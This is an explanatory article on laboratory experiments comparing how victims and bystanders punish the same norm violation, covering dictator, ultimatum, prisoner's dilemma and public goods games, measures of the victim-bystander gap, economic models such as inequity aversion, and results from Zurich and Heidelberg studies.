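# Victims' and bystanders' punishment of the same norm violation

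## Victims, bystanders and how the gap between them is measured

When someone breaks a social norm, the victim may want to punish the offender, and so may bystanders who lost nothing but know what happened. Economists and psychologists call punishment by the victim *second-party punishment* and punishment by a bystander *third-party punishment*. They compare the two mostly through laboratory games played for real money. The best-known comparison, *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004), found that victims punished much more strongly than bystanders did. Later experiments have not always found the same, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters compared.

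Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, define a norm as a "socially maintained" pattern of conformity within a community. People mostly behave in a certain way, and others' reactions, from punishment to praise and inclusion, help maintain this behavior. Laboratory researchers rely more on the idea of a standard that people think others ought to meet, whether or not most do. For instance, players who may divide a sum of money as they please usually keep well over half, and observers still punish them for it. A norm violation is an act that falls short of such a standard.

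Suppose a merchant sells a trader ten sacks of rice, but two of the sacks contain gravel, and a passer-by saw the merchant shovel it in. The trader is the second party, or victim, because the violation reduced his payoff. The passer-by is the third party, or bystander, because the violation left his payoff unchanged. Either man could spend the morning warning people about the merchant, which would cost him perhaps 10 coins in earnings and the merchant perhaps 30 coins in sales. This is *costly punishment*, a sanction that reduces the punisher's own payoff. The *fine-to-fee ratio* is the offender's loss for each unit that the punisher pays, here 3.

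Researchers require punishment to cost the punisher money because anyone can disapprove for free. A person who gives up money to hurt an offender, with no prospect of getting it back, wants something other than money. In a real market, it is hard to establish that a punisher expects no gain. The trader may hope for honest deliveries next time, and the passer-by may buy rice there himself or enjoy being known for speaking up. Fehr and Fischbacher therefore used laboratory experiments in which participants were anonymous to one another and met only once, so a bystander who punished could not expect better deals or a better reputation.

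Whether bystanders will give something up to punish matters because many violations have no single victim. No particular person is worse off when one citizen fails to vote, and a shirker in a large team does almost no harm to each colleague. Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Second vs. Third Party Punishment under Costly Monitoring*, give environmental damage as another example. They also point out that many legal systems forbid victims to impose sanctions themselves, leaving this to third parties. In all these cases, a norm that depends on punishment survives only if bystanders punish violators.

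### The four games

An economic game is a simplified encounter in which the players' choices decide how much money each of them takes home. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) observe in *Economic Games* that a player who wants to look kinder than he is has to give up money to do so. Studies of punishment repeatedly use four games.

In the *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, receives a sum such as 100 points and decides how much to give to a recipient, who has no say. To study punishment, experimenters add a second stage in which either the recipient (the victim) or an uninvolved player (the bystander) can pay to reduce the dictator's points.

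In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so it is already costly punishment by the victim. Someone who refuses 20 points out of 100 gives up 20 to take 80 from the proposer.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Fehr and Fischbacher gave each player 10 points to keep or send to the other, and tripled any points sent. Two players who cooperate get 30 points each, and two who defect get 10 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets nothing.

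In the *public goods game*, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. If the group has four members and the fund is doubled, each point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor, so each member earns the most by contributing nothing, while the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. A free-rider harms every other member of the group, so a true bystander must come from outside it.

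### The gap and its three measures

The *victim–bystander gap* is the difference

G = P2 − P3

where P2 is the punishment that victims impose and P3 the punishment that bystanders impose for the same violation at the same price. If G is positive, victims punish more. If it is zero the gap is missing, and if it is negative the gap is reversed: bystanders punish more than the people who were harmed.

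The formula doesn't specify how to measure punishment. Researchers commonly report the share of people who punish, the average amount spent on punishing (including people who spend nothing), or how steeply spending rises with the severity of the offence. These measures can give different results. Suppose an experiment has 50 victims and 50 bystanders, and an offender unfairly takes 15 points. In each role, 30 people punish, but the victims who punish spend 10 points each and the bystanders who punish spend 5. The share who punish is 60% in both roles, while average spending is 6 points for victims and 3 for bystanders.

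| Measure | Victims | Bystanders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who punish | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Spending per person who punishes | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average spending over all 50 people | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The gap between victims and bystanders depends on whether it is measured by the share who punish or by average spending on punishment. When 60% of each group punish, but victims who punish spend 10 points each and bystanders who punish spend 5, the shares are equal and victims spend twice as much on average. This is because average spending is the share who punish multiplied by what each punisher spends (0.6 × 10 = 6 for victims and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for bystanders). The two measures can even give opposite results. If 40 of 50 bystanders spent 5 points each and 25 of 50 victims spent 10 each, bystanders would punish more often (80% against 50%), but victims would still spend more on average (5 points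 against 4).

Computing the steepness requires at least two offences of different severity. Suppose the same 100 people also face a milder offender who took only 5 points, and that victims and bystanders both spend an average of 2 points punishing him. Victims' spending then rises from 2 points for the mild offence to 6 for the severe one, or 0.4 points for each extra point taken, while bystanders' spending rises from 2 to 3, or 0.1. An experimenter who tested only the mild offence would have found no gap between victims and bystanders.

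Which measure to prefer depends on the question. The share of people who punish is the better measure of how many care about the norm at all. The average is better for judging whether offending is profitable, because the offender's expected loss is average spending times the fine-to-fee ratio. With a ratio of 3, the severe offender, who took 15 points, loses an average of 18 to the invented victim's punishment and only 9 to the bystander's. Offending is therefore unprofitable when the victim can punish but profitable when only a single bystander can. Two bystanders would make it unprofitable again, provided neither spent less because the other was there.

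The disagreement also appears in real data. In the part of Goeschl and Jarke's experiment that repeated the 2004 prisoner's dilemma, 72.7% of participants punished a defector who had exploited a cooperator when they were victims, and the same share did so as bystanders, but they spent 7.6 points on average as victims and 6.0 as bystanders. The difference in spending was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only 22 participants can easily miss a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that there is no gap.

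### What has to be equal

G means something only if victims and bystanders respond to the same violation. One part of that requirement seems safe enough. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, asked dictators, recipients and disinterested third parties separately which norm applies to giving in the dictator game, and the answers did not depend on the role. Victims and bystanders who punish differently there are probably not working from different ideas of what was owed. The rest is up to the experimenter, who has to hold five things equal:

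- The offender's act and what he gained by it. In a prisoner's dilemma a defector may have exploited a cooperator or may have met another defector, and people treat these as different offences. A fair comparison sets victims who cooperated against bystanders who watched a cooperator being exploited.
- The punisher's endowment, meaning the money he has available. The recipient of a stingy dictator has nothing to punish with unless the experimenter gives him something.
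- The fine-to-fee ratio. People buy less punishment when it costs more. The ultimatum game is awkward in this respect because the price changes with the offence: refusing 20 points out of 100 destroys 4 of the proposer's points for each one given up, and refusing 40 destroys only 1.5.
- The number of players. The simplest way to create a bystander is to add a third person to a two-person game, but this also changes how much money is on the table and whom each player can compare himself with. Fehr and Fischbacher avoided the problem by letting recipients punish either their own dictator or the dictator of a different pair.
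- The number of people who could punish. Someone who knows that others can step in may leave the expense to them, so one victim and five bystanders are not a fair match. How much this matters seems to vary from place to place: Kamei, Sharma and Walker found no discernible effect of group size among bystanders in India.

No experiment can give the victim and the bystander the same starting endowment and also make them equally rich when they decide whether to punish, because the loss is what makes someone a victim. If they start with the same sum, the offence leaves the victim poorer. For them to be equally rich when they punish, the bystander has to start with less. Every experiment therefore leaves one difference between the roles besides the harm itself.

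The bystander's wealth relative to the offender's also matters. In the usual dictator design, the bystander has half of what the dictator starts with, so a dictator who keeps everything ends up richer than the bystander too, and the bystander may punish out of envy rather than on the recipient's behalf. Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, tested this by giving some bystanders as much as the offender and others half as much. Those with less reported more envy but did not punish significantly more. This eases the concern about bystanders' motives, but the experiment had no victims who could punish, so it could not measure the gap between victims and bystanders.

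### The strategy method

Experimenters also have to choose when to ask participants for their response. In the *direct-response method*, a participant sees what the offender did and then responds. In the *strategy method*, he says beforehand how he would respond to every possible act. Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders, for example, wrote down how many points they would spend if the dictator gave 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points. The computer then applied the answer that matched the dictator's actual choice. Any of the six answers could be the one applied, so a careless one could cost the bystander real money.

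The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the original version of the strategy method in the 1960s, and it is popular because it collects more data. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game played by 66 pairs, in which only five first movers made the choice that left the responder anything to decide. The strategy method yielded 66 observations, where direct response would have yielded five. The benefit is larger still in research on punishment, because the method shows how each person responds to rare and flagrant violations as well as common ones, which researchers need to know to work out how steeply punishment rises with severity.

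The method also treats participants as if they knew for certain what the offender did. Goeschl and Jarke show formally that being able to name a different punishment for each act, at no extra charge, is equivalent to having that knowledge. Outside the laboratory, a would-be punisher often has to spend resources to find out first. Goeschl and Jarke imitated this by charging a fee to participants who wanted their punishment to depend on the offender's act.

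The more common objection to the strategy method is that people are calmer when they plan a response than when they react to something that has happened. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct response. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed one and nine were mixed. Punishment seems to be an exception, though the evidence comes from only five studies. In all five, people punished less under the strategy method. In one of them, 28% punished a deceptive message under the strategy method and 56% did under direct response.

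The strategy method distorts the gap if it reduces punishment by victims and bystanders unequally. Those five studies examined punishment by victims. Jordan and colleagues compared the two methods among bystanders only, and found no significant difference in how much they punished. Together, the results suggest that planning in advance reduces victims' punishment but leaves bystanders' punishment about the same. If so, experiments that use the strategy method underestimate the gap. This inference is shaky because it compares different games and different participants, and because Jordan and colleagues' bystanders, recruited online, could spend at most 10 cents. A direct test would have to vary both the method and the role in the same experiment.

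## What models of punishment predict about the gap

Whether to expect a gap depends on why people punish. If victims punish to protect their future earnings, bystanders have no reason to join in. If people punish because they dislike anyone who behaves selfishly, a bystander has the same reason as the victim. Economists have expressed several such motives as utility functions, formulas that give each outcome a score. By assuming that people choose the outcome with the highest score, they can calculate whether a victim or a bystander would punish, and how many points each would spend.

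### Self-interest

A person who cares only about his own money never punishes in a game played once, whether he is the victim or a bystander, because punishing is the last move and costs him money for no return.

Pure self-interest predicts that nobody contributes to a public goods game, with or without a punishment stage. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* compares the two kinds of game and finds the prediction roughly right only without punishment. In the final rounds of a dozen games without punishment, 73% of participants contributed nothing. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that allowed punishment, about 80% contributed everything in the final round. Would-be free-riders evidently expected others to pay to punish them.

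Self-interest explains victims' punishment better when the same people meet repeatedly. *The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each per round, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If one player uses *tit for tat*, he cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With an 80% chance of another round after each one, a partner who always cooperates can expect a total of 3 / 0.2 = 15 points. A partner who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 9. A victim who reliably retaliates therefore gives his partner a reason to cooperate, and he benefits from that cooperation.

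A bystander has less to gain from punishing than the victim does. Bendor and Swistak describe three people, A, B and C, who all cooperate with one another until A starts to exploit B. If C punishes A by defecting against him, she risks her own profitable exchange with A, while B gets the benefit of any improvement in A's behavior. Models based on self-interest therefore predict that victims punish when it deters further harm to themselves, and that bystanders stay out of it unless they expect to be the next victim or gain from a reputation for toughness.

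### Reciprocity and fair shares

Adding concern for others to the utility function does not necessarily predict punishment. Someone who only wishes others well will give money away, but he has no reason to destroy a dictator's points, since the recipient gets none of them.

In reciprocity models, people also want to hurt those who have been unkind. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, and in a later one by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, a player judges how kindly another player meant to treat him and responds in kind. A victim who receives nothing from a dictator therefore has reason to punish him, but a bystander does not, because the dictator did nothing unkind to the bystander. These models predict the widest possible gap, in which victims punish and bystanders never do. Fehr and Schmidt point out that Rabin's model covers only two-player games, so applying it to bystanders stretches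 it. Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders did punish, so reciprocity alone can't fully explain punishment.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a different motive. In their model, a person likes money but dislikes holding more or less than an equal share of the total. Consider a dictator with 100 points who has given nothing, a recipient with 0 and a bystander with 50. The bystander has an equal share, a third of the 150 points. If he spends 1 point to remove 3 from the dictator, he has 49 out of 146, which is more than a third. Punishing costs him money and moves him away from an equal share, so he doesn't punish.

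Fehr and Fischbacher note that the prediction still holds if the bystander starts with only 30 points. He then has less than his fair share, but spending a point lowers his share slightly further, from 30/130 to 29/126. If he starts with 40 points, however, spending one moves him from 40/140 to 39/136, slightly closer to a third, so a bystander who cared enough about his share would punish. A victim alone with the dictator, holding 50 points to the dictator's 100, has a third of the total where half would be fair, and if he spends 25 points both end up with 25.

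In the model, the punisher also has no reason to target the offender. A person with less than his fair share in a public goods game can raise his share by punishing anyone, so, as Fehr and Schmidt observe, he is indifferent between punishing the free-rider and punishing another cooperator.

### Inequity aversion

*Inequity aversion* is a dislike of being worse off, or better off, than others. In Fehr and Schmidt's version, each person compares himself with every other player separately. With n players, where x_i is player i's own payoff and x_j another player's, his utility is

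U_i = x_i − [α_i / (n − 1)] Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β_i / (n − 1)] Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players. The first term is his own money. The second is his discomfort at being behind, which grows with α, and the third is his discomfort at being ahead, which grows with β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the total weight of these comparisons the same however many players there are.

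In an illustrative example not taken from Fehr and Schmidt, a dictator holds 100 points and gives nothing. Someone else holds 50 points and can punish him, removing 3 of his points for each point spent.

Suppose the punisher is a bystander and the recipient holds 0. If the bystander spends p points, he has 50 − p left and the dictator has 100 − 3p. The dictator's lead over him is 50 − 2p, and his own lead over the recipient is 50 − p. With three players, each comparison has half weight:

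U = (50 − p) − (α/2)(50 − 2p) − (β/2)(50 − p)

Each point the bystander spends on punishment lowers his own payoff by 1. It also cuts the dictator's lead over him by 2, which is worth α to him, and his lead over the recipient by 1, which is worth β/2. He punishes if α + β/2 > 1.

Now suppose the punisher is the victim, still with 50 points, and the dictator is the only other player. His utility is

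U = (50 − p) − α(50 − 2p)

and he punishes if 2α > 1. Take a person with α = 0.75 and β = 0.25. As a victim he scores 1.5, which is more than 1, so he punishes, and he keeps going until he has spent 25 points and both players have 25. As a bystander he scores 0.875 and spends nothing. An experimenter would find a large gap, although it is the same person with the same values in both roles.

The prediction changes if the victim's game includes a third player, an onlooker who holds 50 points and can do nothing. Each point the victim spends still cuts the dictator's lead by 2, which is worth α now that each comparison has half weight, but it also puts him 1 point further behind the onlooker, which subtracts α/2. He now punishes only if the remaining α/2 is greater than the 1 point he spends. At α = 0.75, α/2 is 0.375, so he stops punishing and the gap closes. If α is 1 and β is still 0.25, the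 gap reverses, because the bystander scores 1.125 and punishes while the victim scores 0.5 and does not. With that β, the gap reverses for any α between 0.875 and 2.

These values are plausible. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population with four levels of α and three of β, chosen to match how people behave in the ultimatum game. Because β cannot exceed α, the levels can be paired in only one way.

| Share of people | α | β | Bystander: α + β/2 | Victim alone with the dictator: 2α | Victim with an onlooker: α/2 |
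|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 8 | 2 |

Anyone who scores above 1 punishes. In this population, 40% of bystanders punish, as do 40% of victims who face the dictator alone, plus some share of the 30% who score exactly 1 and are indifferent. With an onlooker present, only 10% of victims punish. Victims who face the dictator alone therefore punish 0 to 30 percentage points more often than bystanders, and victims with an onlooker present punish 30 points less often. The onlooker also matters in Bolton and Ockenfels's model. The victim then has 50 of 200 points, and his share stays at exactly a quarter however many points he spends on punishment, so he has no reason to punish.

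The payoffs and the number of players can create, close or reverse a gap while people's moral concern stays the same. A gap found by adding a third person to a two-person game is therefore weak evidence on whether victims care more about the norm than bystanders do.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula also leaves out the inequality between the dictator and the recipient, which most people would expect a bystander to care about. Their bystander compares himself with each of them, and he punishes because the dictator is richer than he is. If he had 100 points, punishing would only put him ahead of the dictator, and he would never do it. Jordan and colleagues' results fit this badly, since their richer bystanders did not punish significantly less. The formula also rules out punishing two players who defected against each other if the bystander is richer than both.

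In Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's 1999 model, inequality makes people regard an act as unfair, and they punish to pay it back rather than to make payoffs equal. For the games here, its predictions are similar to those of a model in which people punish to equalize payoffs. Both models predict more punishment by victims in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, which gave victims and bystanders the same number of points with which to punish. Each point a dictator keeps from the victim widens his lead over the victim by 2, because he has one more and the victim has one fewer, but widens his lead over a bystander from another pair by only 1.

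David Levine's 1998 model predicts no gap. In the model, people are altruistic or spiteful to different degrees, and they will pay to hurt someone they believe is selfish or spiteful. A dictator who gives nothing reveals as much about himself to a bystander as to the victim, so both should punish him equally. The model can also explain why a well-off bystander punishes mutual defectors. Fehr and Schmidt object that it cannot explain why dictators give anything away, and that it has difficulty explaining why the same people free-ride in a public goods game without punishment but cooperate in one with it.

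A more recent model raises doubts about whether victims' punishment is evidence about norms. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combine inequity aversion with a moral motive, the weight a person gives to what would happen if everyone acted as he does. In their ultimatum game, a person turns down positive offers if and only if he has some spite, that is, he dislikes the other player being ahead. Moral concern raises the lowest offer a spiteful person will accept, but it never leads to a refusal on its own. The model has only two players, so it makes no prediction about bystanders, but it shows that someone can punish an unfair offer without caring about fairness as a standard.

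### Anger

The anger account assumes that people are angrier about a wrong done to them than about the same wrong done to a stranger. Anger at a wrong done to someone else is called *indignation*. Fehr and Fischbacher model anger as the product of how strongly a kind of event arouses someone and how conspicuous the particular offence is. When a dictator gives less, the offence is more conspicuous to everyone, but being given too little arouses the recipient more than it arouses an observer.

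If victims' punishment is a fixed multiple of bystanders', the gap between them should grow with the size of the violation, which an experiment can check. Suppose that victims spend 0.4 points, and bystanders 0.2, for every point by which a dictator falls short of an equal split. If he falls 10 points short, they spend 4 and 2, a gap of 2 points. If he falls 50 short, they spend 20 and 10, a gap of 10, though victims still spend twice as much. The prediction does not depend on how much money the bystander has.

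The account's weakness is that it does not specify how much weaker indignation is. It is compatible with a large gap, a small one, or almost none if bystanders identify closely with the victim. Only stronger punishment by bystanders than by victims would clearly count against it. It also makes the same main prediction as inequity aversion for Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, so stronger punishment by victims there cannot show which account is right.

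### Evolution and third-party enforcement

Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, regard the punishment of strangers in one-off encounters as an evolutionary puzzle, because the punisher helps others at a personal loss. For victims, the usual explanation is that encounters were rarely one-off. Tit for tat is beneficial in repeated dealings, so a tendency to retaliate against whoever harms you could spread, by inheritance or by learning, and then appear in laboratory experiments where it earns nothing. Bystanders have no such direct benefit, so this argument predicts that they will punish less than victims.

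Bendor and Swistak argue that punishment by victims alone is nonetheless an unstable basis for a norm. Suppose everyone in a community plays tit for tat, and a few people become more tolerant, defecting only after two defections in a row. This makes no difference while everyone cooperates. Then a few newcomers arrive who defect in the first round and afterwards copy their partner's previous move. Tit for tat retaliates, and the two players take turns exploiting each other, earning an average of 2.5 points a round. The tolerant players overlook the first offence and earn 3 a round from then on. They benefit from the punishment without losing points to these feuds, and if people copy whoever does best, tit for tat disappears.

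Bendor and Swistak prove that in any repeated two-person game where the best move depends on what the other player does, and where future rounds matter enough, no fixed strategy that responds only to one's own treatment is *uniformly stable*. A uniformly stable strategy, once common enough, does not become less common, whatever process people use to change their behavior. Such a strategy must therefore also respond to how people treat third parties.

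Third-party enforcement is necessary but not sufficient for this stability. A rule of punishing those who tolerate offenders still fails against people who punish offenders but not the tolerant, and the same problem recurs at each further level of punishment. Bendor and Swistak's solution is a strategy they call conformity. Everyone starts as a friend, and anyone who fails to cooperate with a friend or to defect against a foe permanently becomes a foe. Players need to track only who is currently a friend and what the friends have just done. The strategy is uniformly stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

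Under conformity, the victim and every bystander respond identically to an offender, so there is no gap between their punishments. But bystanders have an incentive to punish, because one who spares an offender becomes a foe himself. An anonymous one-shot experiment removes that incentive. The theorem can therefore explain how people came to have habits of punishing on behalf of others, but not why anyone would act on them in the laboratory. It also doesn't show that stable norms are good, since some of them leave everyone worse off than they could be.

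Carpenter, Matthews and Ong'ong'a (2004), in *Why Punish?*, model the costs more directly. Members of a population meet in two pairs, each with its own public good. Contributors may pay 10 units to take 20 from a free-rider in their own pair, from free-riders in the other pair, or from both. If free-riders, non-punishing contributors and the three kinds of punisher are equally common at the start, free-riders earn 56 and the population averages 63. Contributors who punish only within their pair earn 65.5, and those who punish only outsiders earn 63.5. Free-riders die out, leaving nobody to punish, so punishing costs nothing and all four kinds of contributor survive. If free-riders make up 40% of the population at the start, they take over instead.

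In this model, punishing outsiders lowers the punisher's payoff more than punishing a partner does, so fewer people should end up with the habit. The difference arises only because there are two outsiders to punish and one partner, so the number of players again produces the gap. In *Norm Enforcement*, Carpenter and Matthews (2010) reach a compatible conclusion, that norms of punishing on others' behalf survive in one of two stable outcomes.

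### Predictions that separate the accounts

Most of these models are consistent with victims punishing more than bystanders, so that finding does little to distinguish between the models. Experimental changes that affect one motive but not another are more informative.

| Change to the experiment | Inequity aversion (Fehr–Schmidt) | Dislike of selfish people (Levine) | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bystander is as rich as the offender | Bystander stops punishing | No change | No change |
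| A passive onlooker with 50 points joins the victim's game | Fewer victims punish | No change | No change |
| Chance, instead of the offender, sets the division | No change | No reason to punish | Less punishment |
| The punisher has already brought the offender down to his own level | Punishment stops | May continue | May continue |

An experiment by Sally Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, tested the change in the third row on victims. People in an ultimatum game refused some unequal offers even when a random device had made them, but they demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer. Some victims evidently dislike inequality in itself, and many also respond to the other person's intentions. Fehr and Schmidt accept that α may partly reflect how people interpret intentions, which makes their formula more realistic but harder to distinguish from the other models.

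The fourth row separates two motives that Carpenter and colleagues also distinguish. Someone who punishes to remove a free-rider's advantage should stop once it is gone, and should never punish outside their own group, since that only lowers their standing within it. Someone who punishes because a person broke a norm has no reason to stop once the advantage is gone.

Testing the deterrence explanation requires comparing punishment across rounds. If victims punish in order to be treated better later, they should stop in the last round. Bystanders never had that reason, so they should spend the same as before, and the gap should shrink. If evolution gave people a habit of retaliating, victims may keep punishing in the last round, because a habit can persist when it no longer benefits them.

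## Experiments that put both roles in the same game

Fehr and Fischbacher ran four experiments with university students in Zurich. In two, only a bystander could punish. The other two measured the gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment by letting participants punish in both roles. In all four, each point a punisher spent removed 3 points from the offender, and punishers decided in advance how to respond to each choice the offender could make (the strategy method). The instructions avoided words like "punish" and told participants that they could assign "deduction points".

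### Bystanders alone

The dictator game had 66 participants in 22 groups of three. The dictator started with 100 points, worth 30 Swiss francs or roughly $23, the recipient with nothing and the bystander with 50. The dictator could give the recipient up to 50 points, in steps of 10. He got his role by chance, so he had no good reason to end up richer than the recipient. Fehr and Fischbacher therefore expected bystanders to treat an equal split as the norm, and to punish a dictator more the further he fell short of it.

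At each transfer below 50 points, about 60% of bystanders paid to punish the dictator. Bystanders spent an average of 14 points when the dictator gave nothing, which reduced the dictator's payoff by 42, and close to nothing when the dictator gave 50. They spent another 2.8 points for every 10 points the transfer fell below 50.

Dictators still gained slightly by being selfish. For every 10 more points a dictator held back, he lost 8.4 to punishment and so gained 1.6. A dictator who gave nothing finished with an average of 58 points, against about 50 for one who shared equally. Fehr and Fischbacher also asked the recipients what punishment they expected. The recipients predicted that a dictator would lose 9.9 points for every 10 he held back, leaving him almost no gain. The dictators evidently found the threat less daunting, since they gave an average of 24.5 of their 100 points, compared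 with about 20% in ordinary dictator games without punishment.

The prisoner's dilemma version had 72 participants in 24 groups of three. In each group, two people played the game and the third was a bystander, who then received 40 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing each player. Eleven of the 24 bystanders (46%) punished a player who had defected against a cooperator, and punishment averaged 3.35 points across all 24. Only five (21%) punished a player who had defected against another defector, and the average was 0.58 points. The defector did the same thing in both cases, so bystanders were judging his act by what the other player had done. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that people hold a norm of conditional cooperation, under which a person should cooperate if the other does.

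A defector earns 10 points more than a cooperator whatever the other player does. When the other player cooperated, bystanders took away 10.05 points from the defector on average, which almost exactly cancelled the gain. When both defected, bystanders took away only 1.75 points from each.

### The same people as victims and bystanders

To compare the two roles, Fehr and Fischbacher formed 46 pairs of a dictator and a recipient. The dictator again divided 100 points, though he could now give more than half. Both players then received another 50, so even a recipient who got nothing had points to spend on punishment. In the victim condition, the recipient could punish his own dictator. In the bystander condition, he could punish only the dictator of another pair, whose decision had not affected him.

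The bystander was therefore a recipient too. He had the same endowment as the victim, could punish only one dictator, and had also just depended on a dictator. Fehr and Fischbacher told him how much his own dictator had given, since he would otherwise have guessed the amount. To prevent recipients from trading favors, they never let two recipients punish each other's dictators.

Each participant played both conditions, half in each order, and learned of the second only after finishing the first. Participants punished 3.5 points more as bystanders when they played that condition first than when they had already played as victims. Fehr and Fischbacher therefore based their statistical tests on each person's first condition only, which left 24 victims and 22 bystanders. Because bystanders punished more when they went first, this choice made a gap between the two roles harder to find.

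Victims punished more heavily than bystanders did. For every 10 points by which a dictator fell short of an equal split, victims spent another 4.5 points on punishment and bystanders another 2.1. The fitted spending to punish a dictator who gave nothing was about 24 points for victims and 15 for bystanders.

Because of this gap, a dictator earned the most by giving half when the victim punished, but by giving 10 points and keeping 90 when the bystander did. Holding back 10 more points lost him 13.6 points to the victim's punishment and only 6.2 to the bystander's. Some dictators seem to have foreseen this, since the most common transfer was 50 when the victim could punish and 0 when only the bystander could. The average transfer did not differ.

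The gap was narrower in the share of people who punished. Across both orders, 74% of the 46 recipients punished at least one transfer as victims, and 61% did so as bystanders.

These results count against two of the models in the previous section. Levine's model predicts no gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment. Inequity aversion predicts a gap, but it also implies that a bystander whose own dictator was generous should punish less, because he is less far behind the dictator he can punish. Fehr and Fischbacher found no significant effect of this kind. An anger-based explanation is consistent with both results, but it would be consistent with most other results too.

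The prisoner's dilemma comparison had 94 participants and worked the same way. Each player could punish either his partner or a member of another pair, using 20 extra points that everyone received after the game. Again, Fehr and Fischbacher analyzed only the first condition each person played.

| Punishment of a defector | Victims (48) | Bystanders (46), when the defector's partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
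| Share who punish | 67% | 59% |
| Average spending | 8.40 | 3.09 |
| Spending per person who punishes | 12.6 | 5.3 |
| Defector's loss | 25.2 | 9.3 |

Victims were only slightly more likely to punish than bystanders, but victims who punished spent more than twice as much as bystanders who did, which accounts for most of the gap in punishment.

Defecting gained a player 10 points, but he lost 25.2 if his partner could punish him. A bystander took only 9.3 points from a defector and an average of 1.8 from a cooperator, so a player whose partner cooperated still ended up with more by defecting (30.7 points) than by cooperating (28.3). Two bystanders who each punished this much would have made defecting unprofitable. Fehr and Fischbacher think that norm violations outside the laboratory usually have more than one witness, and conclude that bystanders are likely to be powerful enforcers. That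 depends on whether witnesses leave the punishing to one another, which their design could not test because each offender faced a single punisher.

More people also cooperated when their partner could punish them: 42 of 48, against 31 of 46 when only a stranger could.

Fehr and Fischbacher point out a flaw in the table's comparison. Six of the 48 "victims" had defected themselves, so nobody had exploited them, and people who defect tend to punish less. Comparing only people who had cooperated removes the problem. Among them, 69% punished a defector as victims and 68% did as bystanders, but they spent an average of 9.21 points as victims and 3.65 as bystanders. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if victims and bystanders punished equally. Among people who had defected, victims spent 2.67 points and bystanders 1.93, a difference too small to mean much with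 so few participants.

People who had cooperated were as willing to punish on a stranger's behalf as on their own, but they spent two and a half times as much on punishment when they were the victims.

### Ten ways of dividing money

The two comparisons above used games with an obvious norm. *An exploration of third and second party punishment in ten simple games*, by Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2012), covered a wider range of situations. Each game offered a choice between ways of dividing money, followed by a chance to punish, and the same people took part as victims and as bystanders. The gap between the two roles nearly disappeared, with 60% of victims and 54% of bystanders punishing, according to Zhou, Jiao and Zhang (2016) in *Second-Party and Third-Party Punishment in a Public Goods Experiment*. Goeschl and Jarke report that the bystanders also punished as intensely as the victims.

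Much of the punishment had little to do with norms, so this near-equality does not show that the bystanders cared about the norm as much as the victims did. In an earlier version, *The Envious Punisher*, Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2008) found that people in both roles punished players who were richer than themselves, even when the richer player had chosen the option with the highest total payoff or had made no choice at all.

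Suppose a player can either take 10 points for himself and give another player 10, or take 20 and give 12. The second option is better for both of them, but it makes him the richest person in the game, and an observer with 15 points might punish him for it. Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2011), in *The Dark Side of Altruistic Third-Party Punishment*, report that bystanders punished strongly in situations like this.

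They then asked which motives best explained each participant's decisions. A model in which everyone was either selfish or averse to inequality best explained decisions in both roles. If that model is right, the same person may punish in both roles because someone else has more money, whether or not the richer person did anything wrong. The gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment would then depend on the payoffs the experimenter set, and the average gap over ten sets of payoffs would not predict the gap in any one of them.

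The finding about motives is hard to reconcile with the Zurich result, where bystanders punished about equally whatever their own dictator had given them. Goeschl and Jarke suggest that such disagreements may arise because games in which people only divide money draw attention to who has more, while a prisoner's dilemma draws attention to who let his partner down. If they are right, we can learn more from the ten games about envy than about how people enforce a norm of cooperation.

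### The prisoner's dilemma with a fee for information

Goeschl and Jarke's own experiment directly replicates the Zurich prisoner's dilemma and adds to it. They recruited 134 students in Heidelberg. Twenty-two of them played the original game, first in one role and then in the other. As in Zurich, each point spent on punishment took 3 points from the person punished. The only notable change was that players received 40 extra points instead of 20 before deciding whether to punish.

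Victims in this part spent 7.6 points on punishing a defector and bystanders spent 6.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Victims in Zurich had spent a similar amount, 8.4 points, but bystanders there had spent only 3.1, about half as much as in this part. As a result, a single bystander was enough to make defecting unprofitable. A defector gained 10 points but lost about 14 to the bystander's punishment, after subtracting what bystanders took from cooperators.

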